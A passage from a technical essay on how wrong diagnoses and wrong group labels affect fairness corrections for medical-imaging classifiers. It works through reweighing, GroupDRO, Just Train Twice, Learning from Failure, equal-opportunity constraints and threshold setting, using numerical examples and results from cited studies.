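| Weight of each missed case | 1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.56 |
| Missed cases as a share of total weight | 4% | 10% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Score of sick patients in B if the network can tell the groups apart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Score of all sick patients if it can't | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Balancing by group size gives every patient in group B more weight, whether the label is right or wrong, so it doesn't help sick patients in B if the network can tell the groups apart. If the network can't, balancing gives the wrong labels more influence and lowers the scores of sick patients in both groups.

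Reweighing works better here. B has fewer recorded positives than average, so the method gives its 40 correctly labeled sick patients a weight of 2.2 and its recorded negatives, including the missed cases, a weight of 0.7. This reduces the share of B's truly sick patients who are labeled negative, measured by weight, from 50% to 24%. Reweighing also helps when an image is ambiguous. With correct labels, a patient in B with an even chance of disease should score 0.50. The missed diagnoses lower this score to 0.25, and reweighing raises it to 0.51. The method works so well in this case because the groups' true disease rates, 50% and 40%, are much closer than their recorded rates, 50% and 20%.

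Now suppose doctors overdiagnose patients in B instead. Of its 80 recorded positives, 40 are truly sick and 40 are healthy. The overall positive rate is now 48%, and reweighing gives each recorded positive in B a weight of

0.2 × 0.48 / 0.08 = 1.2

Reweighing gives the 40 false diagnoses more weight. If the network can tell the groups apart, its scores for clearly healthy patients in B rise from 0.25 to 0.32. B has less disease than A, and the false diagnoses already hid part of that difference. Reweighing treats the rest of the difference as an error, and correcting for it pushes B's scores, which were already too high, even higher.

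Reweighing therefore helps when label errors created the difference in recorded disease rates, and harms when they concealed a real one. Underdiagnosis alone is not enough to justify reweighing. In MIMIC-CXR, patients over 80 have more recorded disease than average, but their "no finding" labels are the least reliable. Reweighing by age would give those labels more weight, including the wrong ones.

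Reweighing also depends on doctors missing patients at random. If the 40 missed patients in B all have faint signs of disease and the 40 recorded ones all have obvious signs, every faint case in B has a negative label, and changing the weights cannot make any of those labels positive.

### Why worst-group training chases noise

GroupDRO shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss, even if that loss is high only because the group's labels are wrong.

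Suppose someone flips 20% of one group's labels at random. Even a network that recognises the disease perfectly can't predict which labels are flipped. The best it can do is give sick patients a score of 0.8 and healthy ones 0.2, for an expected cross-entropy of

−0.8 × log(0.8) − 0.2 × log(0.2) = 0.50

In the noisy group, the loss can't fall below 0.50 unless the network memorises individual patients. In a group with correct labels and clear images, it can fall almost to zero. If the losses were 0.50 and 0, GroupDRO with equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1 would give the noisy group 99% of the weight after 100 updates. The clean group would start to regain weight only if its loss rose above 0.50, which happens when the network gives the correct labels a probability below about 0.61. If labels are equally noisy in every group, the minimum loss is the same for all, so the noise alone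 doesn't shift the weights.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, used simulated data to test how wrong labels affect GroupDRO. They trained a simple linear classifier on two groups of 450 cases each and a minority group of 100, with 20% of the training labels flipped in one of the large groups. GroupDRO ended up training only on the group with flipped labels, leaving out the minority. They compared it with a method that favors whichever group's training step most reduces the average loss across all groups. On test data, the loss in the worst group was 0.35 with GroupDRO and 0.25 with the alternative. In a similar test with a deep network and images of handwritten digits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with GroupDRO and 88.8% with the alternative.

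Missed diagnoses have a similar effect. In the 1,000-patient example, half of the sick patients in B have a negative label, so B's average loss can't fall below 0.28, while A's can approach zero. GroupDRO would therefore keep adding weight to B. If the network can tell the groups apart, sick patients in B would still score 0.50, because more weight doesn't change the even split of their labels. The scores of sick patients in A would fall towards 0.50 too if the network can't tell the groups apart.

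The result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues treat each combination of group and label as a separate group. In this example, the 40 correctly recorded sick patients in B would form their own group, and the loss on them would count separately. Sick patients in B would score about 0.72 if the network can tell A and B apart.

GroupDRO often needs early stopping and strong regularisation, which keep the network from memorising wrong labels. The loss for a group with many wrong labels can therefore stay high, which causes GroupDRO to keep raising that group's weight. If one group's weight climbs without any improvement on new patients, the developer should have someone check that group's labels.

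### Why a first model's mistakes are a poor guide

Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a second model on data that repeats the cases the first model got wrong, because they may be exceptions to a shortcut the first model learned. But a good first model's predictions also differ from wrong labels, so the method can repeat wrong diagnoses too.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients are mislabeled, and the first model correctly identifies the true condition of 90% of the mislabeled patients and 90% of the correctly labeled ones.

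| | Label correct (900) | Label wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right about the patient | 810, model and label agree | 90, counted as mistakes |
| Model wrong about the patient | 90, counted as mistakes | 10, model and label agree |

Half of the 180 apparent mistakes are wrong labels. That share would rise to about two thirds if the first model were 95% accurate, so a more accurate first model makes the selection worse.

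If the developer then includes each patient the first model appears to misclassify 20 times and every other patient once, the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 41%. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, the share would rise to 61%, and the second model would learn mostly from wrong labels.

Underdiagnosis makes this especially harmful. In the 1,000-patient example, a first model that has learned to recognise disease but not to tell the groups apart would classify all 80 sick patients in B as sick. The 40 with missed diagnoses would count as mistakes, so each would appear 20 times in the second model's training data with a negative label. If the second model could tell the groups apart, sick patients in B would score about 0.05, compared with 0.50 under ordinary training. If it couldn't, sick patients in both groups would score about 0.35, compared with 0.92.

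### Tests with wrong outcome labels

Experiments with random label errors show how quickly these methods can fail. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure on Waterbirds and CelebA, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. Learning from Failure trains two networks at once and gives more weight to cases that are hard for the first.

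| Accuracy in the worst group | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
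| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

Randomly flipping labels barely affected ordinary training's performance in the worst group, but flipping 20% of them reduced Just Train Twice's average accuracy on Waterbirds to 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of bird. The network had learned to usually give the wrong answer, as one would expect if most of the training cases the method repeated had wrong labels.

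When label errors are random, correcting by known group is much safer than relying on a first model's mistakes. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of networks that had learned their features from clean labels. They compared group weights with RAD, which gives a first model's mistakes more weight, and SELF, which retrains only on the mistakes with the highest loss.

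| Accuracy in the worst group | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, weights by known group | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Waterbirds, SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| CelebA, weights by known group | 86.7% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

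SELF failed on Waterbirds with only 10% of labels flipped, probably because the cases with the highest loss are the most likely to have wrong labels. On an easy dataset of coloured digits, both methods stayed close to 90% even with 30% of labels flipped. Discarding cases from the larger groups held up about as well as weighting on CelebA and slightly less well on Waterbirds.

These tests are favourable to group weights because every group had the same error rate and the researchers kept clean data for choosing settings. In the 1,000-patient example, all the errors are in the smaller group, so balancing by group size raises the errors' share of the total weight from 4% to 10%.

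A loss function designed to resist wrong labels doesn't solve the problem for methods that select a first model's mistakes. Stromberg and colleagues point out that a first model trained with such a loss is more likely to predict the correct diagnosis when the label is wrong. The prediction then differs from the label, so the method still counts the case as a mistake.

### How one percent of random labels can cause a collapse

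Learning from Failure can fail with far fewer errors. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) gives its weight for each case as

first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

The method trains the first network to rely on whatever is easiest to learn. If that network does poorly on a case and the second does better, the case gets a weight close to 1. Such cases may be exceptions to a shortcut, as developers hope, but they may also be mislabeled.

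Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), using a version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own colour in every image, then replaced the labels of 1% of the images with random ones. The test images had the same colours and the same rate of random labels, so a network could do very well by using colour alone.

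Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy and Just Train Twice reached 99.3%, about as high as is possible with the random test labels. Learning from Failure reached only 63.9%. Its accuracy peaked at the start of training and then collapsed.

The formula may explain this. Once the first network has learned the colours, its loss on a correctly labeled digit might be 0.001. If the second network's loss is 0.1, the weight is about 0.01. For a digit with a wrong label, both losses might be 4.6, so the weight is 0.5, which is 50 times as high. If the second network then memorises the wrong label, the weight rises towards 1. This dataset had no real exceptions to the colour rule, so the only exceptions the method could find were wrong labels.

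Just Train Twice probably still worked because the wrong labels were rare and spread across nine wrong digits. Even if it repeated each mislabelled image 20 times, the correct label would remain by far the most common one for every colour. A task with only two labels offers less protection, because all the errors within a class have the same wrong label. The ten-digit test is therefore little evidence of how Just Train Twice would perform with 1% of wrong labels in a binary diagnosis. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization (2023)* reports that the method performed poorly even at a low noise rate.

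### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Some methods set weights with a second model that can pick out only simple kinds of case. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO (2023)* argues that such a model can't easily give extra weight to randomly mislabeled cases, because they share no simple feature, though it could still pick out birds shown outside their usual habitat. In tests on Waterbirds and CelebA with random label errors, this approach clearly outperformed Just Train Twice.

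This protection is weaker when errors follow a pattern, as they often do in medicine. If radiologists tend to miss small effusions, the mislabeled images share a visible feature. The same is true if doctors underdiagnose one group and the images reveal which patients belong to it. A simple model could then identify the mislabeled cases and give them more weight. The results for random errors may therefore be too optimistic for clinical data.

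### Evidence from medical images

Even ordinary training can be sensitive to wrong labels in medical images. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems (2024)*, a review, cites one study in which randomly flipping 2% of labels significantly affected the accuracy of chest X-ray predictions, and another in which having 10% of labels wrong greatly increased errors on new data. It concludes that the effect is greatest in small datasets, but also mentions studies that found deep networks resilient to wrong labels.

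Luo and colleagues tested the corrections on chest X-rays and CT scans without adding any label errors. In one task, 99% of the training images followed a shortcut, with pneumonia cases coming from MIMIC-CXR and healthy cases from ChestX-ray14. In another, the shortcut was a chest drain, which most patients with pneumothorax had. In the third, age was the shortcut for predicting from a CT scan whether a patient would have ischemic heart disease within a year. Only GroupDRO used the true shortcut labels.

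| Overall AUROC | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 99% following the shortcut | 0.592 | 0.644 | 0.719 | 0.797 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.814 | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.826 |
| Heart disease within a year | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.618 | 0.621 |
| Average of all seven tests | 0.738 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.791 |

No method collapsed on pneumonia, although the labels probably contain many errors. In Rafferty and Rajan's review, radiologists accepted fewer than half of the MIMIC-CXR pneumonia labels they checked. The shortcut may have kept reweighting from amplifying these errors. If a MIMIC-CXR patient without pneumonia has a pneumonia label, a first model that uses the hospital to predict the diagnosis will also predict pneumonia. The prediction matches the label, so the case gets no extra weight. However, the test labels come from the same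 records, so a high AUROC partly reflects predictions that match wrong labels.

The heart disease results look more like the experiments with wrong labels, since Learning from Failure and GroupDRO both did much worse than ordinary training. A scan can't fully show who will fall ill within a year, so some patients who look healthy have a positive label and some who look ill have a negative one. The network can't distinguish these cases from wrong labels, and their loss stays high for the same reason. Having only 228 positive cases in the training set may also have contributed.

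## When fairness is measured or enforced on wrong diagnoses

Wrong diagnoses can mislead a developer even if the classifier never learns from them, because hospitals also test classifiers against recorded diagnoses. A correct alert counts as a false alarm if the doctor missed the disease, and a correct all-clear counts as a missed case if the doctor recorded a disease that wasn't there. When wrong diagnoses are more common in one group, a fair classifier can look unfair, and a fairness penalty or group threshold based on those diagnoses can make the classifier worse.

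### What random errors do to measured rates

Suppose first that errors are random within each group, so they don't depend on the image. Let r be the share of recorded positives who are truly sick. Because the errors are random, these patients have the same mix of images as all the group's sick patients, so the classifier flags them at its true TPR. It flags the healthy patients among the recorded positives at its true FPR. Therefore

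measured TPR = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

The same reasoning applies to recorded negatives. If q is the share of them who are truly sick,

measured FPR = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, use equivalent formulas for a problem in nuclear safety, where physicists cannot collect pure samples of neutrons to train on. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

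measured TPR − measured FPR = (r − q) × (TPR − FPR)

Random errors therefore bring the two measured rates closer together and make a useful classifier look less useful.

The table applies this to 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, with a true TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 10%. The last column drops the assumption that errors are random.

| | Correct labels | 30 random missed diagnoses | 90 random false diagnoses | 30 missed diagnoses, mostly of patients the classifier misses |
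|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 100 | 70 | 190 | 70 |
| of whom flagged | 80 | 56 | 89 | 70 |
| Measured TPR | 80% | 80% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Recorded negatives | 900 | 930 | 810 | 930 |
| of whom flagged | 90 | 114 | 81 | 100 |
| Measured FPR | 10% | 12.3% | 10% | 10.8% |

Random missed diagnoses leave the measured TPR unchanged, because the remaining recorded positives are still a representative sample of the sick. They raise the measured FPR, because the classifier correctly flags 24 of the 30 missed patients, and these count as false positives. Random false diagnoses leave the measured FPR unchanged but sharply lower the measured TPR. They affect only a tenth of the healthy patients here, but these patients make up almost half of the recorded positives.

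The effect also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a second group has 600 sick and 400 healthy patients, the classifier has the same true rates, and doctors again miss 30% of the sick. The 580 recorded negatives include 180 sick patients, and the measured FPR is 31.7%. An audit would show a gap of 19 percentage points between the two groups, even though the doctors' miss rate and the classifier's true error rates are the same in both.

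AUROC is not safe either. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, show that with random missed diagnoses alone,

measured AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC + q / 2

If the true AUROC were 0.93 in both groups, the measured AUROC would be about 0.92 in the first and 0.80 in the second. A low measured AUROC is therefore weaker evidence than usually assumed that the model ranks a group's patients badly. In MIMIC-CXR, patients over 80 have more disease than younger adults and less reliable "no finding" labels, so wrong labels could explain part of their lower AUROC.

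Label errors can also distort fairness measurements more in small groups. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped up to 30% of the test labels without changing the trained models. They used tabular data and online comments, not images. In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest. The formulas above don't include group size, so label errors should on average distort TPR and FPR no more in a small group than in a large one. But with few patients, the measured rates depend more on which patients happen to be mislabeled.

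### When the classifier and the labels share mistakes

In the last column of the table, the classifier flags only 10 of the 30 patients whom doctors missed, but all 70 of the other sick patients. Its measured TPR is 100%, although it misses a fifth of the sick patients. This pattern is plausible because faint signs of disease are hard for both radiologists and networks to see. If another group had correct labels and the same true TPR of 80%, the underdiagnosed group would appear better served. A developer enforcing equal opportunity might then lower the TPR in the group that doctors already underdiagnose.

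Fogliato and colleagues calculate how wrong a measured rate can be when nobody knows which cases are missing. They studied tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers test these tools against arrests, but many crimes don't lead to one. Their method also applies to the second column of the table, where the classifier flagged 56 of 70 recorded positives and 114 of 930 recorded negatives. If the hospital suspects that 30 of the recorded negatives are missed diagnoses, the classifier may have flagged anywhere from none to all of those patients. The true TPR is therefore between 56% and 86%, and the true FPR between 9.3% and 12.7%. The measured TPR is too high whenever the classifier finds a smaller share of the missed cases than of the recorded ones.

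Such ranges can be too wide to be useful. The risk tool COMPAS had a measured AUROC of about 0.69 for white defendants. If another 12% of them had reoffended without being caught, the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires some knowledge of which defendants reoffended without being caught.

Two studies of image segmentation, where a network outlines a structure in a scan, show how shared and unshared mistakes can affect a fairness audit. Both use the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) tested a network that outlines vertebrae and discs in MRI scans of the neck. They scored its outlines of 76 scans against experts' outlines, then against those of another network trained on some of the same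 expert outlines. The average Dice score was 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the other network, because the two networks made similar mistakes.

The fairness results changed as well. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups when experts supplied the reference, but 11 did with the machine-made reference, all of them for age. Yet the difference in median Dice score between the best and worst age groups had fallen from 0.027 to 0.006. This smaller gap was statistically significant because scores within each group varied only about a quarter as much. An audit that reported only p-values would have been misleading, since it would not have shown that the gap had shrunk.

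Machine-made labels can also exaggerate a gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast MRI scans for which both experts and an automated program had outlined the tumours. The program's outlines were worse for younger patients. For a network trained on expert outlines, the gap in average Dice score between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 when measured against the experts' outlines and 0.056, or 40% larger, when measured against the program's. A network trained on the program's outlines had a gap of 0.066 when measured against the experts', so the bias in the labels had also widened the real gap.

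### How equal opportunity can undo missed diagnoses

Random missed diagnoses don't change the measured TPR, so a classifier with equal TPRs on the recorded diagnoses also has equal TPRs on the true ones. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl prove a stronger result, that under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity on biased records produces the most accurate classifier for the true diagnoses.

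For example, suppose group A has 800 patients and group B has 200. In each group, 30% of patients have images that suggest disease, and 90% of those patients are sick. Among the rest, 10% are sick. The best rule flags the patients whose images suggest disease. Doctors record diagnoses correctly in group A but miss half of the sick patients in group B at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
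| Images that suggest disease | 240 | 60 |
| of which recorded as positive | 216 | 27 |
| Other images | 560 | 140 |
| of which recorded as positive | 56 | 7 |

Ordinary training searches for the rule whose predictions differ from the fewest labels. In group B, flagging the 60 patients whose images suggest disease produces 40 mismatches, while flagging nobody produces only 34. A classifier that can tell the groups apart would therefore stop flagging anyone in B.

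Equal opportunity prevents this. If the classifier flagged nobody in B, its TPR there would be zero, so it would have to flag nobody in A either. It would then disagree with 306 labels, whereas the best rule disagrees with 120. The best rule also satisfies equal opportunity, with a measured TPR of 79.4% in both groups (216 of 272 and 27 of 34). Having to match the TPR in the correctly labeled group keeps the classifier from following the wrong labels in the other.

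The proof needs group B to be small enough, or the missed diagnoses few enough. Let b be group B's share of patients, e the share of its sick patients whom doctors miss, and η the share of patients for whom the best rule is wrong about the true condition (10% here). When missed diagnoses are the only problem, the condition simplifies to

b × e < (1 − 2η) / (2 × (1 − η))

In the example, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.44. If B makes up at most a quarter of the patients and η is below a third, the condition holds unless doctors miss every sick patient.

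The other assumptions are demanding:

- The best rules flag the same share of each group and are equally accurate in both, so the disease must be equally common.
- Doctors miss sick patients at random, and never record a healthy patient as sick.
- The classifier can use a separate rule for each group.
- The dataset is unlimited, and training always finds the best rule that meets the requirement.

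Equalized odds doesn't work here because missed diagnoses raise the measured false positive rate (FPR). In the example, the best rule has a measured FPR of 4.5% in group A and 19.9% in group B, so a developer who required equalized odds would reject that rule.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity is also inadequate, but that doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions when missed diagnoses are the only problem. Demographic parity doesn't depend on diagnoses, and the best rule satisfies it by flagging 30% of each group. Demographic parity does fail if sick patients from B are also missing from the data, because the best rule then flags a smaller share of B's recorded patients.

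Reweighting also recovers the best rule when diagnoses are missed at random, but it can fail when there is a second bias. Suppose a quarter of the patients in each group are sick. In group B, all 100 sick patients get a scan, but only 100 of the 300 healthy ones do, and doctors then miss 50 of the sick. The records show 50 positives among 200 patients, which is again a quarter. Because the recorded rates are the same in both groups, reweighting changes nothing, although half of B's sick patients have a negative label. Equal opportunity still works here.

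*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions and model classes. It still requires that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust, and that the amount of bias meets certain conditions. If the disease is harder to see in one group, the most accurate classifier may have different TPRs across groups, and forcing them to be equal can reduce accuracy even with perfect labels.

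### How equal opportunity can harm the correctly labeled group

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) reaches a much less favourable conclusion for labels with errors in both directions, at rates that may differ between groups.

One of their examples uses two yes-or-no features, which could stand for two signs on an image. In Group A, which has 400 people, everyone with the first sign is sick. In Group B, which has 600, everyone with at least one of the signs is sick. Half of each group is sick. Group A's labels are all correct, but a random quarter of Group B's are wrong. The classifier's only inputs are the two signs, so it has to use the same rule for both groups.

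| | Ordinary training: flag the first sign | Equal measured TPR: flag the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TPR, A and B | 100%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| True TPR, A and B | 100%, 67% | 50%, 67% |
| True FPR, A and B | 0%, 0% | 50%, 0% |

Equal opportunity makes the records look fair, but it halves the true TPR in A and gives half of A's healthy people a false alarm. Group B gains nothing overall, because the 100 additional sick people the new rule finds are offset by 100 it no longer finds. This is levelling down, and the developer wouldn't know that the true rates were still unequal.

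Their first theorem covers two groups whose patients and images are alike. One group's labels are correct, but in the other, sick and healthy people are mislabeled at the same rate. The theorem states that if a classifier has the same measured true positive rate (TPR) in both groups, its TPR must equal its false positive rate, so it is no better than chance.

If a classifier can treat the groups differently, its developer has other options, but they can be harmful too. In the earlier case of 90 false diagnoses, the measured TPR was 46.8%. Suppose another group has correct labels and a TPR of 80%. The developer could equalise the two measured rates by making the classifier miss more than half of the sick patients in the correctly labeled group. The developer could instead lower the threshold in the mislabeled group until its measured TPR reaches 80%. If the scores of sick and healthy patients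 form bell curves of equal width, the classifier would then flag about 59% of that group's healthy patients.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect on Adult, a census dataset often used to predict income. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's unchanged, and trained one classifier normally and another that was required to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

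| | Women, ordinary | Women, equal TPR | Men, ordinary | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| TPR | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| FPR | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |

Accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points for men, whose labels were correct, and by 3.3 points for women. These figures must come from correct test labels, since even perfect predictions would match only about 70% of the women's labels after flipping. Measured against the correct labels, the gap in TPR shrank from 4.7 to 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore evidence that the requirement can greatly reduce accuracy, but not that it hid an unequal TPR.

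A second experiment on Adult is better evidence of hidden unfairness. The researchers required equalized odds and flipped 10% to 40% of the women's labels. On correct test labels, the largest gap in TPR or FPR was 0.5 percentage points after training on correct labels and 3.8 to 7.2 points after training with the flipped labels. The label errors were synthetic and none of the data were medical, so the results indicate that hidden unfairness can occur, but not how large it would be in a hospital.

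The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All the errors in Blum and Stangl's 2019 model fall on one group, although Wang and colleagues describe them as uniform across groups. The more important difference between the papers is the direction of the errors. Blum and Stangl allow only missed diagnoses, which leave the measured TPR correct when they are random. The harmful cases involve false diagnoses, which lower the measured TPR.

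Medical records contain both kinds of error. Doctors' underdiagnosis of one group resembles the favourable case, at least if they miss patients at random. Software that overlooks the word "no" in a radiologist's report creates false diagnoses. Developers should be wary of requiring equal true positive rates on labels with false diagnoses, especially if the software makes more mistakes with one group's reports.

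### A flawed formula and what survives

Much of the general theory in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* depends on a formula, its Lemma 1, that calculates true rates from measured ones. For the TPR, it is

TPR = (1 − e) × measured TPR + e × measured FPR

where e is again the share of sick patients whom doctors miss. The formula gives wrong answers in the first example of this section. With 30 random missed diagnoses, e is 0.3 and the measured rates are 80% and 12.3%, so the formula gives a TPR of 59.7%. The true value is 80%. With 90 false diagnoses and none missed, it gives 46.8%, although the true value is again 80%.

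One step of the proof wrongly assumes that, once a patient's recorded label is known, the true condition gives no further information about whether the classifier will flag that patient. Wang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. But it makes its predictions from images, and a sick patient's image shows signs of disease whatever the doctor wrote down. Among patients recorded as negative, a useful classifier will therefore flag the sick more often than the healthy. The assumption generally fails for new patients, though it holds for training images if the network has memorised their labels, because its predictions then repeat the records.

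With random errors, solving the two measured-rate formulas gives the correct version:

TPR = measured TPR + (1 − r) / (r − q) × (measured TPR − measured FPR)

The theorem about two identical groups still holds if the classifier has the same true rates in both. In the correctly labeled group, the measured TPR equals the true TPR. In the mislabeled group, it is r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR, where r is the fraction of positive labels that are correct. The two measured TPRs can be equal only if r is 1, meaning no false diagnoses, or if the TPR equals the FPR. The theorem assumes label errors in both directions, so r is below 1 and the TPR must equal the FPR, which makes the classifier useless.

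A second theorem states that if label errors are equally common in every group, equalized odds on the recorded diagnoses guarantees equal TPRs on the correct diagnoses. This holds only if the disease is also equally common in every group. In the earlier example, doctors missed 30% of the sick in both groups, but the measured FPRs were 12.3% and 31.7% because the groups had different rates of disease. Forcing the measured FPRs to match would have made the true rates unequal.

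According to the paper's third theorem, when error rates differ between groups, the true gap in TPR is the difference between the measured TPR and FPR multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates of missed diagnosis. The first factor is right, but the second should be the difference between the groups' values of (1 − r) / (r − q). If the only errors are random missed diagnoses, the correct second factor is zero, and the hidden gap is in the FPR instead. Records can therefore still hide unfairness, but a hospital can't use the paper's formula to calculate how much. The paper's corrected fairness requirements also rely on the same lemma, but its corrected loss function doesn't, because it uses known error rates.

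### Setting a threshold on wrong labels

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* tested these effects with a network that classified mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. The researchers grouped the 192,090 images by scanner maker rather than by patient demographics. Hologic scanners produced 89% of the images, GE 8% and Fujifilm 3%, and a network could tell the makers apart perfectly. The researchers also assigned images at random to three artificial groups that no network could tell apart.

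Radiologists grade breast density from A to D, and the study counted C and D as dense. The researchers relabeled 30% of patients with grade C as non-dense, in one group at a time. Using either the correct or the altered labels, they set one threshold for all images so that 10% of non-dense validation images were flagged as dense. They then tested the network on correct labels.

The researchers first looked at the direction along which the network's features varied most. With correct labels, the four grades lay roughly in order along this line. Wrong labels in one artificial group moved dense images in all three groups towards the non-dense side. Wrong labels in the Fujifilm or GE images mainly moved that maker's images, which fits the theory that errors stay within a group when the network can identify the group. However, wrong labels in the Hologic images shifted the features of all three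 makers' images, which the theory doesn't predict for perfectly separable groups. The researchers suggest that these errors were so frequent that the network associated them with the whole dataset.

| Group with wrong labels | Labels used for the threshold | TPR, Fujifilm | TPR, GE | TPR, Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
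| Fujifilm | Altered | 0.728 | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Hologic | Correct | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Hologic | Altered | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.518 |

When the wrong labels were in the Hologic images, the network still detected 89.8% of dense Hologic images with a threshold set on correct labels, but only 51.8% with a threshold set on altered labels. The network's scores were the same in both cases, so the entire drop came from the threshold.

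The measured-rate formula largely explains this. If the validation images resemble the full dataset, about 21% of the recorded negatives from Hologic scanners were actually dense. At the correct threshold, the network flagged 89.8% of dense and 9.6% of non-dense Hologic images, so its measured FPR would have been about 27%. To lower the overall measured FPR to 10%, the researchers' procedure had to raise the threshold until the network missed nearly half of the dense images. The true FPR for Hologic images fell to 1.2%. Blanchard and colleagues had pointed out the general problem that fixing the FPR on wrong labels usually doesn't fix the true FPR.

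Wrong labels in the Fujifilm images caused a different problem. Checking the validation labels raised the Fujifilm TPR only from 0.728 to 0.750, because Fujifilm supplied too few images to move the shared threshold much. The true FPR for Fujifilm images had also fallen, from 6.9% to 1.3%, which suggests that the network had learned to give these images lower scores in general. A separate threshold set on correct Fujifilm labels might fix much of this, but the study did not test one.

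A developer who suspects random missed diagnoses can take a simpler precaution and choose the threshold by its TPR instead of its FPR. Random missed diagnoses leave the measured TPR unchanged, so a threshold that finds 90% of the recorded cases should also find about 90% of the true ones. If false diagnoses are the main problem, it is safer to use the FPR. Neither choice helps if doctors tend to miss the same patients as the classifier.

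## What happens when the demographic label is wrong

Ordinary training doesn't use demographic labels, so errors in them don't affect the resulting classifier. The errors matter when a developer measures a performance gap between groups or tries to close it. Hospital records put many patients in the wrong group, and annotators often disagree about skin type. Such errors usually make gaps look smaller than they are and weaken corrections, but errors that depend on the image can hide a gap completely.

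### How errors hide a gap

Suppose two groups have equal numbers of sick patients, and a classifier detects 90% of the sick patients in group A and 70% of those in group B. Hospital staff record the wrong group for a random 20% of the sick patients in each group. Of the sick patients recorded as A, 80% belong to A and 20% to B, so their measured true positive rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The same calculation gives 74% for B. The measured gap is therefore 12 percentage points, although the true gap is 20.

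Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove the general rule:

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Here α is the share of patients recorded as A who truly belong to B, and β is the share recorded as B who truly belong to A. For a gap in TPR, both shares are calculated among sick patients only. The rule assumes that errors are random within each true group, so that misrecorded patients resemble the rest of their true group. In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6.

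These shares depend on the sizes of the groups as well as on how often staff make mistakes. Suppose 900 patients belong to A and 100 to B, with the disease equally common in both. If staff record the wrong group for 10% of each, they record 90 patients from A as B and 10 patients from B as A. Half of the 180 patients recorded as B are therefore from A.

| | Correct records | 10% wrong in each group | 30% of B recorded as A |
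|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 900 | 820 | 930 |
| of whom truly B | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Recorded as B | 100 | 180 | 70 |
| of whom truly A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Measured TPR, A and B | 90%, 70% | 89.8%, 80% | 89.4%, 70% |
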